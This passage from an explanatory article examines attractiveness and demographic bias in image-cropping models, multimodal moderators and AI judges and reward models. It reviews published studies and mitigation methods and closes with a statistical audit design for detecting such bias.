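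Users had also complained that Twitter's model cropped photos of women to their bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of each gender and found that at most three crops per group missed the head. But when Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane tested the model on 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events for *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, it cropped 138 of them (41 per cent) to the body.

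Both teams traced crops that seemed to focus on women's bodies mainly to details such as sports numbers, logos and accessories. The model probably wasn't reacting to the bodies at all. A moderation audit could make a similar mistake by assuming that a bikini photo was flagged because of the bikini. Prabhu and colleagues deliberately chose photos with logos in the background, so their rate of such crops doesn't apply to ordinary pictures.

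In 2021 Twitter began showing photos with standard proportions in full on its phone apps and let users preview how each picture would appear. It concluded that people should decide how to crop their own images. This was a more complete remedy than adjusting the cropping model, because a photo shown in full doesn't need to be cropped.

### Judging words next to a face

Leniency toward attractive people would matter most when a moderator has to interpret words, since an impression of the author can more easily affect how an ambiguous joke is read. The evidence for this leniency is indirect. In the filter experiment by Gulati and colleagues, a more attractive face made models more likely to call someone friendly rather than hostile. A model that rates an author as friendly might also interpret a borderline comment more generously, but the experiment didn't include any comments to judge.

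*Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness*, a 2025 workshop paper by Kamruzzaman and Kim, combined comments with faces. They asked four open models to label 1,500 texts for politeness and another 1,500 for offensiveness, each on a five-point scale. The prompt indicated a person's race and gender either in words, such as "a Black woman", or with one of 300 photographs.

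Written identities affected the labels more than photographs did. When the identity was written, Gemma 3 chose "not polite at all" and "very offensive" far more often for Black people than for others. The racial gaps were generally smaller with photographs but didn't disappear. Gemma 3 also chose "barely polite" more often for men when the prompt named the gender, but more often for women when the prompt included a face.

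The models may have reacted less to photographs because they couldn't always tell the person's race. Llama 3.2 identified only 76 per cent of Black faces correctly, which would weaken any effect of race. But Gemma 3 identified 99 per cent of them and still reacted less to photographs, so recognition errors can't be the whole explanation.

The study's prompts have the model predict how a person of a given race would rate a text. That makes the person the reader, although the abstract describes the texts as "attributed to" people of different races. A harsher label may therefore mean that the model predicts Black readers would take offence more easily. This makes the study less relevant to moderation than it first appears, because it doesn't show how the model would treat a Black author.

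That expectation doesn't seem to reflect real differences between readers. Kamruzzaman and Kim compared the labels with ratings from people of the same race and gender, and adding the identity usually didn't improve agreement.

They didn't test attractiveness, but they could with little extra work, because their photographs come from the Chicago Face Database, which includes people's ratings of how attractive each face is. Comparing those ratings with the models' existing answers would show whether the models label attractive faces differently, although again only for readers.

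### The same post with two faces

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of whether a multimodal moderator judges the same post differently when its author is more or less attractive. Such a test is feasible, even for commercial systems. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) audited four cloud-based text moderation services from the outside, partly by changing which group a text mentioned and checking whether the result changed. It found that bias involving women had mostly gone, but bias involving LGBTQ+ people and people of colour remained.

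A test for attractiveness bias would use three versions of the same face in each post: an average-looking original, a more attractive edit and a less attractive one. The caption, clothes, pose, visible skin, lighting and background would stay the same. Human raters would check that the faces also matched in apparent age, expression and femininity.

The test needs harmless posts and posts that break a rule, with separate sets for harassment and sexual content. People should label the posts without seeing the faces, or their own halo effect could bias the labels. They can read comments as text alone and apply the written rule to photos with the face covered.

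The model would then judge every version under one rule at a time. Comparing the more attractive version with the less attractive one gives two measures:

ΔFP = (harmless posts flagged only with the attractive face − harmless posts flagged only with the plain face) / all harmless posts

ΔFN = (violations allowed only with the attractive face − violations allowed only with the plain face) / all violations

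Here FP stands for false positives and FN for false negatives. Their signs distinguish the possible biases:

| Treatment of attractive people | ΔFP | ΔFN |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient | Negative | Positive |
| Stricter | Positive | Negative |
| Less accurate | Positive | Positive |

Suppose the model judges 2,000 harmless comments with each face, and flags 30 only with the attractive face and 70 only with the plain one. ΔFP is (30 − 70) / 2,000, or −2 percentage points. Its standard error is about √(30 + 70) / 2,000, or 0.5 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Random changes between runs add about equally to both counts, so they largely cancel out in the difference.

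Borderline posts would be the most informative, because almost any moderator will judge clear cases correctly. But a test of only borderline posts would exaggerate how many decisions change on a real platform, so researchers would have to weight the results by how common such posts are. They should also report results for men and women separately, since a sexual-content filter may penalise attractive women but not attractive men.

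False negatives for sexual content are the hardest to test, for the reasons that stopped Leu and colleagues. Researchers could test a milder rule, such as a ban on underwear, with pictures of invented adults. Platforms could also run the test themselves on posts they have already removed.

Whether any leniency affects real users depends on whether the platform's moderator receives the comment and photo together. If separate systems check the comment and the photo, an attractive face can't make an insult seem milder, but it can still trigger the filter for sexual content.

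## Ways to reduce the effect

If a developer removes the photograph from an application before the model scores it, the applicant's face can't directly affect the score. If the task requires the picture, the other remedies usually leave some of the effect in place.

### Withholding the image

An irrelevant picture can change a score. Lee and colleagues had models judge answers to text-only questions, then added a random picture. On their stability measure, where 1 means the scores never changed, Claude Opus 4.5 got 0.81 without its reasoning mode and 0.93 with it. If a typical score has room to move by about seven points, these results mean average changes of 1.3 and 0.5 points. Rerunning the model on unchanged input would change scores by about 0.5 points, so it seems to have ignored the picture only when using its reasoning mode.

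Withholding the image does little harm when it contains no relevant evidence. When HireVue dropped visual analysis, it said the analysis no longer added significant value. But a judge needs the picture if it is scoring a generated image, a page design or a holiday photo. Even then, the developer can sometimes hide part of it, such as a face. For a handwritten exam, one model can transcribe the answer and another can grade the transcript. Handwriting could still affect the mark, because the transcriber will probably make more mistakes on untidy pages.

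Removing an image that the judge needs is risky because a high score doesn't show that the judge had enough evidence. In Lee and colleagues' tests, many judges barely lowered their scores when a black rectangle replaced the image.

### Asking human raters a different question

Developers of human preference models can try to reduce the bias when they collect people's choices. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering and colleagues found that asking about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference weakened the bias, but attractive faces kept most of their lead in the simulated leaderboard.

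Mannering and colleagues also suggest learning from ImageReward, whose raters wrote descriptions and gave separate scores before they ranked the images. This may focus raters on the picture's quality and slow them down. But the evidence that slower raters are less biased is weak. Careful people may be both slower and less biased, in which case slowing other raters down wouldn't help.

Rating each criterion separately takes a lot of work. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) had nine doctoral students compare written answers about images, one criterion at a time. The students spent 289 hours producing 1,425 usable judgments, or about 12 minutes each, partly because three people judged every item. Comparing two portraits should be quicker, but PickScore needed more than half a million choices. Changing only the wording adds almost no work for a new dataset, but an existing reward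 model won't improve until its developer collects new choices and retrains it.

### Telling the model to ignore appearance

Hwang and colleagues tested two prompts meant to make GPT-4.1-mini less sensitive to cosmetic changes. In one, they told the model to disregard superficial or stylistic changes that don't affect how well the picture matches its instruction. In the other, they asked it to reason step by step before scoring. The table shows how many points each change added to the average score.

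| Change to the picture | Standard prompt | Told to disregard superficial changes | Asked to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| More brightness | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Altered mid-tones | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Black border | +0.14 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Instruction written on the picture | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Boxes drawn around objects | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.07 |

Neither prompting the judge to reason nor telling it to disregard superficial changes removed the bias. Hwang and colleagues focus on percentages, which make reasoning look more helpful than it was. With reasoning, the border's effect fell from 10.4 to 7.4 per cent, but mostly because the average score for unaltered pictures rose from 1.36 to 1.72. The instruction to disregard superficial changes lowered that average to 1.27 and left the score increases from those changes almost the same.

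This comparison didn't include the beauty filter, which had raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores by only 0.05 points. An instruction to ignore attractiveness might work better on questions where looks have a large effect, such as whether someone seems confident. But I doubt it would work well, because a judge can't correct for an influence it doesn't recognise, and most of Nisbett and Wilson's students couldn't recognise what had influenced them.

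Telling a judge what to check may help more. Lee and colleagues had three models inspect the question, image and answer separately before giving a score. Average reliability across their nine tests rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but hardly changed for LLaVA-Critic-7B. Several of these tests measure whether a judge detects missing or mismatched evidence, but none measures whether it ignores how attractive a face is.

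### Separate marks in separate requests

When a judge gives several marks in one reply, its mark for style can influence its mark for the argument. Sunkavalli roughly halved the correlation between essay marks by requesting each mark separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate requests as its main method for the same reason.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how much verdicts change when a judge considers all the criteria together instead of separately. Qwen3-32B checked medical conversations against lists of up to ten criteria, both one at a time and all at once. The two methods agreed on 89 per cent of individual verdicts, but only 36 per cent of conversations received the same verdict on every criterion. Random variation explains little of the disagreement, since repeated runs of the same request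 agreed at least 98 per cent of the time.

Separate requests can be expensive, because ten criteria need ten requests that each include the full conversation. The researchers therefore trained models to give the same verdicts when judging all the criteria in one reply as when judging each separately. For an 8-billion-parameter model judging answers to science questions, the share of answers on which all verdicts matched rose from 22 to 59 per cent. The same training didn't improve Qwen3-32B on the medical conversations.

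Newer judges may benefit less from judging each criterion in a separate request. Xiong and colleagues used pairs of written answers to open-ended questions about images, where people preferred one answer on some criteria and the other on different criteria. GPT-4o recognised at least one of these conflicts in 66 per cent of pairs when it judged each criterion separately, but in only 39 per cent when it judged them together. For GPT-5 the figures were 63 and 61 per cent, and judging the criteria together slightly raised its accuracy.

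Asking for each mark in a separate request doesn't help much if every request includes the photograph. If an attractive face adds 0.2 points to each of five marks, the total rises by one point whether the judge gives the marks together or separately. A developer can reduce the effect more by sending the picture only with the requests that need it. For example, a developer grading presentations could include the slides in the request for a design mark but only their text and data in the request for an accuracy mark.

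### Using several judges

Averaging several judges reduces the errors that differ between them, but not a bias they share. Suppose judge j scores a candidate as:

Sⱼ = Q + bA + eⱼ

Suppose each judge's score is the candidate's quality, plus random error, plus a bonus for an attractive face that is the same for every judge. If the errors are independent, averaging the scores of nine judges cuts the standard deviation of the error to a third but leaves the bonus unchanged.

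A panel can even make looks matter more. In the earlier example, a judge adds 0.2 to attractive candidates' scores, makes random errors with a standard deviation of 1 and selects the top tenth. That judge selects plain candidates at 78 per cent of the rate of attractive ones. With a panel of nine such judges, the figure falls to about 72 per cent. The panel makes better choices overall, but the bonus is larger relative to the spread of its scores.

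In practice the judges' other errors aren't independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The effective number of independent judges is:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, n is only 2.2. Adding more judges with the same φ could not raise n above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. On another dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

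*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that the most accurate models shared even more of their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) concludes that mixing model families isn't enough to make errors independent.

Those studies used text tasks, but judges can share an attractiveness bias too. If every judge on a panel is more likely to call someone confident when a beauty filter has been applied to their photo, averaging the judges' answers leaves the bias in place. A panel would help if some judges favoured attractive people and others marked them down, but the developer would have to measure each judge's bias first.

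### Correcting a reward model's scores

Mannering and colleagues correct the score after the reward model has produced it. They want scores to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it, so for other prompts they try to reduce the mutual information between score and attractiveness.

Mutual information measures how much one quantity tells you about another, and is zero if they are unrelated. For attractiveness A and score S, it is:

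I(A; S) = Σ p(a, s) log₂ [p(a, s) / (p(a) p(s))]

The sum covers every combination of attractiveness a and score s, and p is the share of images with those values. Here is an invented example with 100 images:

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive face | 35 | 15 |
| Plain face | 15 | 35 |

Half the faces are attractive and half the scores are high, so each cell would contain 25 images if looks and scores were unrelated. The mutual information is:

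2 × 0.35 × log₂(0.35 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.15 × log₂(0.15 / 0.25) ≈ 0.34 − 0.22 = 0.12 bits

One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Before seeing the face, you have one bit of uncertainty about whether the score is high, and seeing the face removes about 12 per cent of it. Real scores take many values, so the researchers use kernel density estimation, which turns data points into a smooth distribution.

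They then look for an adjusted score Ŝ that makes this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

The first term penalises changes to the original scores, and the second penalises any remaining connection with attractiveness. λ sets the balance between them. The adjustment itself is a straight line:

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

Suppose β₀ is −1, β₁ is 0.5, and a separate model estimates attractiveness from 0 to 1. An image that scores 10.0 with an attractiveness of 0.9 drops to 9.6. A second image that scores 9.5 with an attractiveness of 0.2 rises to 9.8, so it now ranks above the first.

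The researchers made 10,000 face images with each of five generators. They used 1,000 from each generator to fit the two numbers and the other 9,000 to test them. The table shows the correlation between score and estimated attractiveness, averaged over the five generators, and the highest correlation that remained for any single generator.

| Reward model | Average before | Average after | Highest after |
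|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| HPSv3 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| MPS | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness falls from 0.33 to 0.09. Some correlation remains because the loss also penalises changes to the scores. The researchers set λ, the weight on mutual information, to eight times the variance of the scores. If scores and attractiveness follow bell curves, the penalty on score changes is averaged over images, and the mutual information uses natural logarithms, this setting should leave about a fifth of a weak correlation. HPSv3's 0.33 would become about 0.07, close to the actual 0.09. A higher λ would remove more of the correlation but change the scores more.

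### Problems with the correction

The correction depends on an imperfect model's estimates of attractiveness. If that model underrates older faces, the correction will give older people a bonus. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits that model's biases.

They also used the same estimator to fit the correction and to test it, so the test can't detect bias tied to aspects of attractiveness that the estimator misses. Suppose the estimates correlate at 0.8 with people's ratings, and the estimator's errors are unrelated to the scores. Even if the correction removed all correlation between the scores and the estimates, 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent, of the original covariance between the scores and people's ratings would remain. A better test would have people rate the faces in the 9,000 test images, or a sample of them.

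The correction can also go too far, because it aims to make scores unrelated to attractiveness across all images, a form of demographic parity. If a generator sometimes draws crooked eyes, the faces with that flaw will be worse drawn and less attractive. A reward model that correctly penalises crooked eyes will give attractive faces higher scores, and the correction will remove part of that justified difference. Mannering and colleagues show that the correction changes the scores little, but they don't show that the corrected scores measure quality better.

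One solution is to estimate the bonus from counterfactual pairs. If making a face more attractive by 0.4 while changing nothing else raises its score by 0.2, β₀ should be −0.5. Crooked eyes wouldn't affect this estimate as long as both versions had them.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) offers another option, multicalibration, which adjusts a judge's probabilities to make them accurate within many groups. For example, if a judge gives pictures with attractive faces a 70 per cent chance of winning but people choose them only 60 per cent of the time, the adjustment lowers the judge's estimates for such pictures. They can still win more often when they really are better. But if the people choosing also favour attractive faces, the adjusted judge will match their bias, so the method needs labels from people who judged quality regardless of looks.

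If a developer fits the correction separately for each generator, a generator that draws prettier faces than its rivals keeps its whole advantage in average score on a leaderboard. β₁ doesn't affect the mutual information, so minimizing the loss sets it to keep each generator's average score unchanged. To remove the advantage, the developer would have to use the same β₀ and β₁ for every generator.

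Mannering and colleagues tested the correction only on finished images. If a developer trained a generator on the corrected score, the faces would change during training and the original fit might stop working. The generator could also learn to produce faces that people find attractive but the estimator scores low.

### Training judges on edited pairs

A developer could also train the judge to ignore attractiveness. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) applies this approach to other biases by training judges on examples with controlled changes to irrelevant cues.

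The closest work on multimodal judges trains them to notice relevant changes. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) started with correct answers about images. They changed a visible detail in each answer, such as an object's colour, and made one version with plausible reasoning and another with faulty reasoning. They rewarded the judge for ranking the correct answer first and the version with both faults last.

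On comparisons where only the visible details were wrong, this training reduced the judge's error rate from 23.5 to 14.3 per cent. It also reduced the rate of errors where the judge could identify the detail correctly but still preferred the wrong answer, from 14.1 to 7.6 per cent. Park and colleagues edited the answers, not the pictures, so their results don't show whether similar training would reduce attractiveness bias.

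No published study seems to have trained a multimodal judge on pairs of faces that differ only in attractiveness. Such training could use this loss:

L = (f(x) − y)² + γ (f(x₁) − f(x₂))²

Here f is the judge's score, y is a trusted score for item x, and x₁ and x₂ are the attractive and plain versions of the same item. The second term penalises different scores for the two versions, and γ sets the size of that penalty. Without the first term, the judge could avoid the penalty by giving every item a 5. The trusted scores need to come from people who didn't see the faces, or the judge will learn the scorers' bias.

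### What a routine audit should contain

An audit should test the whole system that makes the decision, including its prompt, image size and cut-off score. As in the moderation test, it should test each application with an average-looking face, a more attractive version and a less attractive one. Beauty filters like the one Gulati and colleagues used are an easy way to make the more attractive version, but human raters should check the filtered images.

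The auditor should rerun unchanged applications to measure random variation, and present any pairs in both orders, because order can affect even accurate judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapping the positions of the answers changed 32 per cent of verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7 per cent from the much more accurate MiniMax-M2.7.

The results should include separate estimates for men and women, since opposite biases can cancel. Abdel Magid and colleagues use a regression that allows the effect of race to differ by gender. The same approach works for attractiveness:

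S = β₀ + β₁ × attractive + β₂ × woman + β₃ × (attractive × woman) + ε

In this equation, β₁ is the effect of an attractive face for men, and β₁ + β₃ is the effect for women. If good looks add 0.3 points for men and subtract 0.3 for women, β₁ is 0.3 and β₃ is −0.6, even though the two effects average to zero. Larger audits can add terms for age and race.

The employer should decide before the audit how large a bias is acceptable. If it invites the top tenth of applicants and wants to stay above the four-fifths threshold, the bonus for attractiveness must be below about 0.13 standard deviations of the scores. This assumes the same setup as before, with half the applicants attractive and equal quality in both groups. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the limit is about 0.19 points.

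If the score difference between two versions of an application has a standard deviation of one point, an auditor needs about 220 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bonus of 0.19 points. To test men and women separately, the auditor needs about 220 pairs for each. A result that isn't statistically significant isn't enough to pass the audit, because the true bonus could still be above the limit. For example, an estimate of 0.10 points from 220 pairs has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.23.

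The audit also needs applications that differ in quality, because a model that gives everyone the same score would show no attractiveness bias. The employer should repeat the audit whenever the model or prompt changes.
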